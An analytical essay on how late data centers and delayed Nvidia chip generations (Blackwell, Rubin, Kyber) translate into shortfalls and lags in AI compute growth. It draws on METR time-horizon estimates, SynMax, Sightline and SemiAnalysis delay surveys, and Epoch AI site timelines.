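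The growth rate in these measurements is more certain than the time horizons themselves. The interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it then used. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with uncertain human completion times. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a shift that large would move the date of a milestone by a little over four months.

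*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a problem with the power law. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the historical growth came from this easier range, so the average growth rate may not be a reliable guide to how much compute longer tasks will take.

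Time horizons on ordinary work are far shorter than extrapolated METR horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, an extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

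Starting from 12 minutes, a work month is almost ten doublings away. Those doublings would take until about the fall of 2029 at 3.6 months each, and until mid-2032 at seven months each. Much of that growth would come after 2028, so a compute slowdown that barely delays the milestone on benchmarks could still delay it by years in everyday research.

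## From late projects to a shortfall in total compute

The formulas so far apply a delay to the whole trend at once, but data centers are delayed individually. News reports in 2026 gave estimates from 30% to 50% for the share of that year's planned data centers that were late. These percentages don't measure the shortfall in total compute, because a site that opens three months late reduces compute only for those three months, and the delays don't reduce compute at sites already operating.

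Suppose a share f of capacity arrives d years late and the rest arrives on time. The punctual part supplies 1 − f of the trend and the late part f × g^(−d), for a total of:

1 − f × (1 − g^(−d))

If capacity grows fourfold a year and 40% of it is three months late, the late portion is at g^(−d) = 71% of its trend level and the total is at 88% of trend. Delaying the whole trend by 1.1 months would give the same total.

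Adding up the missing capacity gives the same 12% shortfall. Only capacity due in the last three months can still be missing. With compute growing fourfold a year, that capacity is 29% of the total due so far, and 40% of it is missing, which is 12% of the total.

Longer delays increase the shortfall, but never beyond the late share. If the same 40% is six months late, the total is 80% of trend, and if it is a year late, 70%. Canceling it would leave the total at 60% of trend, or 4.4 months behind.

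For short delays, the equivalent slip is close to f × d, which is 1.2 months in the example, and it hardly depends on the growth factor. At the 2.6-fold growth of the world's installed stock, the total would be 92% of trend instead of 88%, but the equivalent slip would still be 1.1 months.

The shortfall stays at 12% only if the same share of every new batch is late. If that share rises every year, the lag keeps lengthening.

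The late share must also be measured as a share of compute, but surveys often count sites. If the late 40% of sites hold 70% of the compute, total compute is 79% of trend and the equivalent slip is two months. If the late sites are small and hold 20% of the compute, the equivalent slip is half a month.

### Why the average slip overstates the loss

When sites are late by different amounts, their average slip overstates the shortfall in total compute. Suppose compute again grows fourfold a year, with half the capacity on time and the other half a year late. The average slip is six months, and a uniform six-month slip would leave the total at 50% of trend. The actual total is half of 100% plus half of 25%, or 62.5% of trend, the same as for a uniform slip of about four months.

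The difference arises because each further month of delay removes less than the month before. If everything is six months late, returning half the capacity to its original date adds 25 points to the total, while delaying the other half by another six months removes only 12.5. For any mix of delays, the total is the average of the separate g^(−d) values, which by Jensen's inequality is never lower than the value at the average delay.

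A narrower spread of delays makes less difference. If half the capacity is three months late and half is nine months late, the total is 53% of trend, the same as if all of it were five and a half months late.

Some sites also open early. *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), from SynMax, which tracks construction from satellite images, reported in June that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters. It also showed about 4.5 GW slipping to late 2027. If half the capacity came three months early and half three months late, the average slip would be zero, but the total would be 6% above trend.

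### The 2026 delay estimates

The 40% figure also comes from SynMax data. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that about 40% of the US sites due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. SynMax looks for physical milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, company statements and interviews.

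One of its examples was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is to equip for OpenAI. The plan was ten buildings and 1.4 GW, due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, only one of which had signs of construction. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic.

The companies denied the delays. OpenAI said its build-out was on schedule, Oracle said every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and the developer SB Energy defended its site in Milam County, Texas. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the Stargate partners (OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank) do not share their timelines (Latitude Media, 2026). At Shackelford, later evidence favors SynMax. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no computing equipment online in July, and Epoch AI projects that the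 full campus will not be complete until the last quarter of 2028. A first building could still have met Oracle's undisclosed target date.

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that sells data on energy projects, instead built a database of 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of these, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had not progressed beyond the announcement. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, and Sightline concluded that 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity was unlikely to come online that year.

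For comparison, Sightline reported that 26% of expected capacity was late in 2025, while Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and Latitude Media describe the figure as about a quarter of 110 projects. Coverage of the 2026 estimate has the same ambiguity, since Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) applies the 30% to 50% range to projects. The two shares are equal only if late projects are of average size. Olivia Wang, the Sightline analyst who co-wrote the report, told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. If their sites are also smaller, the late share of capacity is below the late share of projects.

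Even in the worst case, 2026 would be a record year for new capacity. According to Axios, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025. If half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 is late, 8 GW would still open that year, about a third more than in 2025. If 30% is late, additions would almost double.

The third estimate is from a white paper by researchers at Oxford and Marex, a financial services company that trades metals and energy. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarizes the white paper's argument. The researchers distinguish the curve of announced capacity from the curve of delivered capacity, and argue that the prices of copper, transformers and electrical steel follow the announcements. They expect some of the announced capacity to come years late or never. Marex funds the research program and does business in the same commodity markets.

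### The dispute over the denominator

Writing for SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected the Sightline figures in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. By then, June 2026, the figures had reached a wide audience through Bloomberg. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-2026 forecast by only about 1% for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer rents space to tenants.

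They argue that Sightline's count of capacity under construction is too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the US, not counting outside developers. They also argue that the projects Sightline expected to be late were mostly early announcements that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis places such projects in 2028 or later. One of its examples is Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Satellite images show no physical progress there. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, nearly five times the highest demand it has ever served.

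Sightline's own numbers give some support to the first objection. Its range of 50% to 70% means that 8 to 11 GW of the 16 GW would open on time, but only 5 GW was under construction early in the year. The other 3 to 6 GW would have to go from announcement to operation in ten months, although Sightline estimates that construction normally takes 12 to 18 months. Either its range is too optimistic or it missed a good deal of construction.

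SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a competing data center model to technology companies and investors, and the article promotes that model throughout. A forecast that barely moves can also be wrong, and in June there was no actual end-2026 count to check it against. Knuhtsen and colleagues do describe real delays. A developer in New Jersey promised the cloud company Nebius a 50 MW building in four months and, by their estimate, took ten or eleven. They expect Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico in 2029, though Oracle had told investors to expect it in the first half of 2027.

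Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Sightline compared projects with their announced dates, while SemiAnalysis compared its forecast with its own earlier forecast, which had already discounted the announcements. Half of the announced capacity could therefore be late without changing the SemiAnalysis forecast.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* shows how this can happen. It checks a September 8, 2025 list of 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that capacity came online on time, but projects missing from the list brought the total to about 10 GW. The list's total was therefore within 10% of the actual total, even though half the listed capacity didn't arrive on time.

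SynMax sells the forecasts that it was testing, and its count of new projects may include some that it had overlooked in September. The test still suggests discounting its warnings. Where the reported date was earlier than SynMax's median forecast, 69% of the capacity slipped. If the same share of the 40% of capacity covered by its warning slipped, about 28% of capacity would be late. The slips averaged 282 days for the 12 projects with the least plausible dates and 106 days for the next 39.

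### The estimates as a slip of the trend

The next table converts the estimates to months of lag so they are easier to compare, again using 2.6-fold growth a year. Sightline's estimate needs a separate calculation because it gives the share of the year's additions still missing on December 31, rather than the length of the delay. At 2.6-fold growth, 62% of the stock at the end of 2026 should have arrived during the year. If 30% to 50% of that is missing, the total is 18% to 31% short. The calculation for SynMax's test is similar, but uses about ten months of additions instead of twelve.

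| Estimate | Assumption | Share of trend | Equivalent slip (months) | Main missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of US sites late | Each three months late | 92% | 1.1 | Size of the late sites |
| 40% of US sites late | Each six months late | 85% | 2.1 | Size of the late sites |
| 30% of 2026 capacity absent at year-end | Projects typical of all new compute | 82% | 2.6 | Chips planned for each project |
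| 50% of 2026 capacity absent at year-end | Projects typical of all new compute | 69% | 4.6 | Chips planned for each project |
| 35% of AI data centers behind schedule | Each six months late | 87% | 1.8 | Length of the delays |
| 50% of AI data centers behind schedule | Each six months late | 81% | 2.6 | Length of the delays |
| End-2026 forecast moved by 1% | Revision was downward | 99% | 0.1 | Gap between forecast and trend |
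| End-2026 forecast moved by 5% | Revision was downward | 95% | 0.6 | Gap between forecast and trend |
| 10 GW online by June 2026, with 11 GW on the old list | Projects typical of all new compute | 95% | 0.6 | New projects expected in September 2025 |

The larger slips in the table are probably too large for a forecast based on the compute trend. Forecasters fit that trend to capacity that came online in years when many projects were already late, so it includes ordinary delays, and only additional delays pull compute below it. If we treat the 26% figure for 2025 as normal, Sightline's range for 2026 implies an extra slip of 0.4 to 2.4 months instead of 2.6 to 4.6. However, one earlier year is weak evidence of what is normal, and Sightline expects conditions to get harder. Wang points out that developers planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the present shortages of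 labor and equipment.

All of the estimates also count buildings or gigawatts without weighting them by chips. A gigawatt of the newest chips does far more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, so one late site with new hardware can outweigh several others. The best guess from this evidence is a lag of one or two months behind the worldwide trend, though it could be four or five months if the late sites hold an unusually large share of the new chips.

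### When the first gigawatt sites opened

Delays at the largest sites can be measured directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five US data centers would pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. The forecast used facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead, but Epoch AI's later site pages mostly give IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so a site reaches 1 GW of facility power at roughly 770 MW of IT power.

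The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's newest timelines. It counts slips from the middle of the forecast month.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | First date above 770 MW of IT power | IT power then (MW) | Facility power (GW) | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 910 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 946 | 1.23 | 4 |
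| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | None planned | 636 since June 14 | 0.83 | Not applicable |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | April 15, 2027 (projected) | 804 | 1.05 | 11 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 824 | 1.07 | 3.5 |

No site met its forecast date, even though the forecasts came from an independent analyst rather than a developer's publicity. The "actual" dates are also estimates. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and assumes a later start if cooling or power equipment is missing. Epoch AI's IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

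New Carlisle's date is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the site's IT power rose from 626 to 910 MW in March, when five more buildings opened. A separate satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also dates the site's first gigawatt to March.

Colossus 2 had 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June, so it may have crossed the threshold some weeks before June 15. Epoch AI's November 6 ranking still listed it at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, but Epoch AI's newer overview puts it first, at 1,246 MW. This discrepancy does not affect the crossing date. SpaceXAI had planned to reach a gigawatt 12 months after construction began, but took about 15.5 months.

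Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* infers November 1 from how long an earlier building took, so the delay would be longer if those buildings are still not running. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI had already changed their expected date in April, from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was working.

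The other two sites show that a slip can be partly a correction of the forecast. Fairwater Atlanta finished its third and fourth buildings in June, three months after the forecast date, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no further growth. The site is complete at about 0.83 GW, which is 0.17 GW short of 1 GW. Epoch AI had called it borderline, and it was slightly smaller than expected, so a delay does not explain the shortfall.

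Prometheus is harder to interpret. In April, Epoch AI stopped counting five of the site's data centers and a tent building because an industry expert said they were not the kind of AI facilities it had assumed. In early September, it still expected the site to reach 785 MW of IT power by October 30, enough for a gigawatt of facility power. Infrared drone footage then showed only four of six new tents in operation, and another twelve were waiting for their power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, from October, puts the site's passing of a gigawatt in April 2027, so about half of the 11-month slip appeared in a single revision. The date also depends on the ratio of facility power to IT power. At a ratio of 1.4, the site passes a gigawatt in January 2027, and at 1.2, in July.

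The five sites were forecast to have at least 5 GW of facility power between them by the end of July 2026. Only two had passed a gigawatt by then, but the other three were partly open, and the five together had about 3,270 MW of IT power, or 4.3 GW of facility power. Their total was therefore 15% below the forecast, even though 60% of the sites had not reached a gigawatt. Their combined facility power passed 5 GW around the start of November, three months late. The four sites with measurable delays were five months late on average, mostly because of Prometheus.

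These sites now hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's installed compute. If they were three months late and everything else was on time, worldwide compute would be 2% below trend, or about eight days behind.

### The record depends on one site

Delays do not average out in this way for the largest single data center. New Carlisle held the power record from June 2025 until Colossus 2 overtook it a year later. If the five buildings that opened there in March 2026 had been three months late, the record would have stayed at 626 MW until mid-June, 31% below its actual level. Epoch AI estimates that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the shortfall would have equaled more than five months of growth. The same buildings held about 215,000 H100-equivalents, around 1% of the world's stock at the time.

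Competition partly protects the record from delays. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt four months late, but this did not delay the world's first gigawatt site, because New Carlisle got there first. When several sites of similar size are close to opening, the timing of the record depends only on the fastest, but when one site is far ahead of the rest, as New Carlisle was in the spring of 2026, any delay there delays the record too. A developer that wants to train a model in one place has to plan around such a delay, even when total compute is almost on trend.

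## Delays that stay fixed or are made up

A late chip or data center leaves a lasting gap only if it delays the ones that follow. Nvidia usually develops its next chip while it is still fixing the current one, and several companies build giant data centers at the same time. If the next chip or site still arrives on schedule, the earlier delay is made up. This is most likely when the two projects have separate teams and suppliers, so that problems with one don't take engineers, factory lines or cash from the other.

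Whether a delay is made up also depends on orders and spare capacity. A customer who waits three months for a chip still adds the planned capacity, only later. If the customer cancels, that capacity isn't added, and if the reason is a shortage of money, next year's order will probably shrink too. To deliver the late chips alongside the ones due next, the industry needs more factory lines, installation crews and power than its normal schedule uses. Without them, the late chips keep waiting or delay the next ones.

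### A two-generation timeline

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Generation A, due on January 1, 2027, adds 3 million, and generation B, due a year later, adds 12 million, so the developer plans to quadruple its compute each year. Generation A then arrives six months late.

| Date | Plan (millions) | A late, B on time (millions) | A and B both six months late (millions) |
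|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| October 1, 2027 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| April 1, 2028 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| October 1, 2028 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If B keeps its date, the developer has caught up and has lost only the work that A's chips would have done in the first half of 2027. If B is also delayed by six months, the result is a fixed lag. The two cases are identical until January 2028, and both are on plan in October 2027. A forecaster therefore can't learn much from A's delivery about which case is under way, and has to watch B's date instead.

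A backlog is easier to clear in a fast-growing industry because it is small compared with the next batch. If A's chips were still waiting when B arrived, crews able to install B's 12 million H100-equivalents in four months would need about one more month for A's 3 million, or somewhat longer because older chips need more racks for the same computing power. If the developer canceled A but took all of B, it would have 13 million H100-equivalents instead of 16 million, which is 1.8 months behind plan. The worst case is that B builds on A's design, because B can then slip by more than A did.

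### Blackwell: late chips without a dip in sales

Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. In early August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by *The Information* that a design flaw had delayed Blackwell, with no big shipments expected before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia replied that production was on track to ramp up later in 2024.

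A day later, SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), which traced the trouble mainly to packaging, the step that joins processor dies and memory into one unit. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use a new method from the manufacturer TSMC, in which small silicon bridges connect the dies. The materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, which can warp the package, and Nvidia reportedly had to redesign the bridges. TSMC also had too few packaging lines for the new method and was still converting old ones. This shortage limited how quickly Nvidia could catch up, since even corrected chips could not ship faster than TSMC could package them. Patel and colleagues expected the delay to affect the number of chips shipped more than the date of the first shipments, and they expected extra Hopper chips to fill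 part of the gap.

Both Nvidia's reply and the press reports turned out to be roughly right. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its data center compute revenue in the following quarter. The table adds up Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of Nvidia's sales, in millions of H100-equivalents.

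| Quarter | Hopper | Blackwell | Total | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 | +27% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | +19% |
| Q3 2024 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | +22% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 | +49% |
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 1.70 | +37% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.90 | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 0.13 | 2.24 | 2.37 | +25% |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 26% a quarter. Sales never fell, but they grew a little slower than that in the middle of 2024 and then much faster for two quarters. Compared with a line of steady growth from the first quarter in the table to the last, sales were about a month behind in the third quarter of 2024 and almost two months ahead in the first quarter of 2025.

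This looks like a small delay followed by catch-up, though a change of chip generation can produce the same pattern even when nothing is late. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Measuring the delay would require knowing what Nvidia would have sold without it.

A substantial loss could go unnoticed while sales are rising, according to a rough calculation. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent about $7.7 billion on Blackwell chips, which offered about 1.9 times the performance per dollar of Hopper. If those chips had come one quarter earlier and replaced Hopper chips of the same total price, Nvidia would have sold about 1.07 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter instead of 0.83 million. Its actual sales would then be 23% below what they could have been, or about three months behind a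 trend of 2.5-fold growth a year. The shortfall would be only about 5% of the world's installed stock, which was then around 5 million H100-equivalents.

### What the sales series leaves out

Epoch AI derives its estimates from Nvidia's revenue and from estimated prices, then converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales. About 70% of the fiscal quarter that ended on January 26, 2025 fell in 2024. The series therefore puts about 70% of that quarter's Blackwell chips in 2024, even if Nvidia shipped most of them in January. This smoothing would also hide a dip in sales that lasted a few weeks.

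The Blackwell figures are also probably too low. Epoch AI's model estimates 2.54 million chips through October 2025, while Nvidia has disclosed 3 million. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia and TSMC had been aiming for more than a million chips a quarter. The series gives about 890,000 for the third quarter of 2025, so even if we correct for the undercount, Nvidia reached its target rate only around that quarter.

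The series also misses any delay between sale and use. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, and the delay moved from the chips to these racks. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* described months of work on overheating, leaking coolant, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Suppliers said they had begun shipping the racks at the end of the first quarter. By then, on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had already sold about 720,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. Some went into simpler servers, but much of the computing power behind the rebound in sales can't have been running yet.

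### Whether Blackwell delayed its successors

Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell, came next. Suppliers had trouble installing its new circuit board, so Nvidia went back to the previous design to stay on course for the third quarter of 2025. This meant giving up a feature that would have let customers replace a single faulty chip. Epoch AI's figures show Blackwell Ultra outselling the original Blackwell in that quarter. A company can meet a date by making the product less ambitious, although here the change did not reduce the product's peak computing power.

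Rubin, the next full generation, also shows no sign of being pushed back by Blackwell's delay. Nvidia's first substantial Blackwell sales came 27 months after its first Hopper sales, and its first Rubin sales came 21 months after Blackwell's. We would expect a shorter gap if Rubin kept its original date, although we can't tell from the gaps alone what Nvidia had planned.

The wider totals are consistent with Nvidia and its rivals having mostly made up the delay. Epoch AI estimates that new installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025. If the trend was 2.5-fold, that was enough to recover about one month. Nvidia's sales grew by 12% in the second quarter of 2025, and growth returned to 25% the next quarter. Had it stayed at 12% a quarter, sales would have grown 1.6-fold a year, and the Blackwell delay would have marked the start of slower growth.

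### Rubin: a smaller share, but on Nvidia's own date

In April 2026, the market research firm TrendForce cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end chip shipments that year from 29% to 22% (*Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments*, 2026). It blamed the time needed to validate a new type of memory, a change of networking hardware, higher power consumption and the demands of liquid cooling. It raised Blackwell's expected share from 61% to 71% and lowered its forecast for growth in total shipments only slightly, from 26.8% to about 26%.

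The number of chips therefore hardly falls, but computing power does, because slower Blackwell chips replace the missing Rubin chips. The forecast implies about a quarter fewer Rubin chips. If Rubin is 2.5 times as fast as Blackwell, about the speedup from the H100 to the first Blackwell, the new mix has 7% less computing power, which equals about one month of growth in new capacity. If Rubin is 3.5 times as fast, the loss is 10%, or nearly a month and a half of growth.

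Nvidia denied any delay. It had confirmed production in January and sampling in February, and on May 31 it announced that production shipments would begin in the fall (Nvidia, 2026). In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that reports of a delay were "not true" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Nvidia then forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter ending in October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*).

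Nvidia met the date it gave in May for Rubin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Rubin's first quarter of sales at $20 billion, and Nvidia confirmed on November 17 that its Rubin racks had shipped. TrendForce may also have been right, because it was comparing Rubin's volume for the whole year with its own earlier forecast, not with a date Nvidia had announced.

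Nvidia calls Rubin's ramp the fastest of any product in its history. Rubin's revenue in its first quarter was nearly twice Blackwell's, but it made up only 19% of data center revenue, compared with about a third for Blackwell. The racks seem to have gone better than Blackwell's did. Some were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius by mid-November, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货*, a Chinese news item on the results. Rubin reuses Blackwell's Oberon rack design, so suppliers had one less new thing to get working.

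Other companies' chips also helped to keep new capacity growing while customers waited. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, not far below Nvidia's total sales a year earlier. But having several suppliers protects total capacity growth only if they don't need the same scarce inputs. A shortage of memory or of TSMC's packaging lines could delay production of several chip designs at once.

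More spending can also partly make up for a late chip generation. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110% in the year to October. Even if a dollar had bought no more computing power than a year earlier, Nvidia would have sold 2.1 times as much. At that rate, new capacity would fall behind a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year by a little over two months each year. In October, Epoch AI found hints of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and its data ended in July, before the first Rubin sales. Epoch AI suggested that the hints might reflect a lull between generations.

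The next few quarters will show whether the slowdown was temporary. Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's compute sales within one quarter of its first substantial revenue. If Rubin instead stays near a fifth of data center revenue through the first half of 2027, and Blackwell sales don't grow fast enough to compensate, the one-month loss implied by TrendForce's forecast will keep growing.

### Kyber: the following generation slips for its own reasons

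Rubin Ultra, the version due in 2027, was meant to use a new rack called Kyber, which links 144 chip packages instead of 72. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the circuit board that carries every connection between the chips. Analysts say the board has 78 layers, measures close to a square meter, and does the job of more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia had reportedly also dropped a stopgap that joined two older racks back to back, after its largest customers objected.

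Nvidia answered, "Our roadmap is intact." It did not say whether it meant the original schedule or a revised one, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out a move to 2028. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called the roadmap "on track", again without mentioning Kyber in the results announcement.

If the report is right, the following generation was also delayed, but not because Rubin was late. TrendForce attributed Rubin's problems to memory, networking, power and cooling, while Kyber's problem comes from a board that the 2026 Rubin racks don't contain. The two delays can still add up, but they can be worked on at the same time.

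Kyber's delay would not necessarily reduce the total number of H100-equivalents, because that total is based on the chips' peak speed, regardless of how many chips a rack connects. Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra in 72-package racks in 2027, with the same peak computing power per package, although very large models might run less efficiently.

A change to the chip itself could matter more. Shortly before the Kyber report, Nvidia reportedly replaced the planned Rubin Ultra, which had four compute chiplets in a package, with a version that has two chiplets and half the computing power. Each package now needs half as many compute chiplets, so Nvidia could make up the difference by selling twice as many packages, if TSMC has enough packaging capacity and buyers have enough space and power. Otherwise, the 2027 generation could arrive on time and still bring a smaller increase in computing power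 than planned. Growth would be slower if Feynman, the generation after Rubin, also arrived late or scaled back.

### A flat record for the largest site

The size of the largest single AI data center is about to stop growing temporarily, even if every builder keeps to its schedule. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and it expected a return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. The forecast implied a 15-month wait for the next record, while the longest wait since September 2024 had been five and a half months.

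The length of a wait is a poor predictor of the size of the next jump. The five-and-a-half-month wait ended in February 2025, when Colossus 1 doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The coming plateau also looks longer because Colossus 2 was more than a month ahead of the June trend line in November, though that line is based on only ten past records.

Smaller sites keep growing in the meantime. In Epoch AI's June projections, five sites that do not hold the record add about 3.1 million H100-equivalents between July 2026 and the end of September 2027:

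| Site | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| QTS Cedar Rapids, first stage | 0.99 |
| Crusoe Abilene Expansion | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 0.49 |
| Amazon Ridgeland | 0.46 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.44 |

Together they add twice the present capacity of Colossus 2 but don't change the record for the largest site, so a forecaster who looked only at that record would see no growth over those months.

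The plateau mostly reflects companies' earlier decisions. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so a site that could break the record in spring 2027 would have had to start construction in early 2025. Epoch AI's data on the sites that should end the plateau begins around then: December 2024 for Hyperion, January 2025 for QTS Cedar Rapids and May 2025 for Goodnight. Separate companies are building these sites, and none has to wait for Colossus 2.

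Because two large sites are due within weeks of each other, one late opening would not prevent the recovery. If QTS Cedar Rapids slipped by six months and Hyperion kept its date, the record would still reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If both slipped by six months, the record would stay at Goodnight's 2 million until QTS Cedar Rapids opened in mid-May 2028. It would be more than nine months behind its trend when Hyperion opened in July 2028, and that lag would stay fixed if later sites grew at the old rate from that level.

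Slower growth would show up in the sites after Hyperion. To keep growing 3.3-fold a year from 3.7 million H100-equivalents, the record has to reach about 12 million by January 2029. Faster chips would provide part of the increase, but a site of that size takes about two years to build, so work has to start around the end of 2026 unless a company can expand an existing campus more quickly. Epoch AI's June projections list nothing larger than Hyperion, but they cover the largest sites only until April 2028. If satellite images and permits still show no such project by mid-2027, the record will probably fall short of 12 million in January 2029, even if Goodnight, QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion all open on time.

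## Delays that add up to slower growth

Delays lower long-run growth when they keep adding up. That can happen when each project has to wait for the previous one, when bigger projects take longer to build, when one input grows more slowly than the rest, or when revenue from one project has to pay for the next.

### When every cycle slips

Suppose compute grows in cycles of P years, each of which multiplies it by g^P, and no cycle can begin before the previous one ends. If every cycle takes s years longer than planned, compute still grows by g^P per cycle, but over P + s years. The annual growth factor falls to:

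g^(P/(P+s))

If compute would grow fourfold a year on two-year cycles but each cycle slips by six months, growth falls to 4^0.8 (since 2/2.5 = 0.8), or about 3.0-fold a year. A three-month slip per cycle would leave 3.4-fold growth, and a one-year slip 2.5-fold. Only the ratio of slip to cycle length matters, so a three-month slip on a one-year cycle slows growth as much as a six-month slip on a two-year cycle. With a planned cycle of P years and a slip of s years, the lag behind the original trend grows by an average of s/(P+s) years per year, or 2.4 months a year for the six-month slip.

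The formula assumes that the whole slip delays the next cycle. If builders make up half of it by starting some of the next cycle's work early, the effective slip is three months, and growth falls only to 3.4-fold.

### Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm nodes

Delays slowed Intel's progress through its manufacturing nodes, the generations of chip-making technology that fit more transistors into the same area. According to AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, Intel started production on a new node every two years from 1999 to 2011. The next two nodes were both late.

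| Node | Date on the two-year rhythm | Intel's targets | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | 2011 | 2011 | 2011 |
| 14 nm | 2013 | Late 2013 | Late 2014 |
| 10 nm | 2015 | Late 2016, then second half of 2017, then late 2018 | 2019 |

The 14 nm date is generous, since most devices with the new chips came out in the first half of 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017*.

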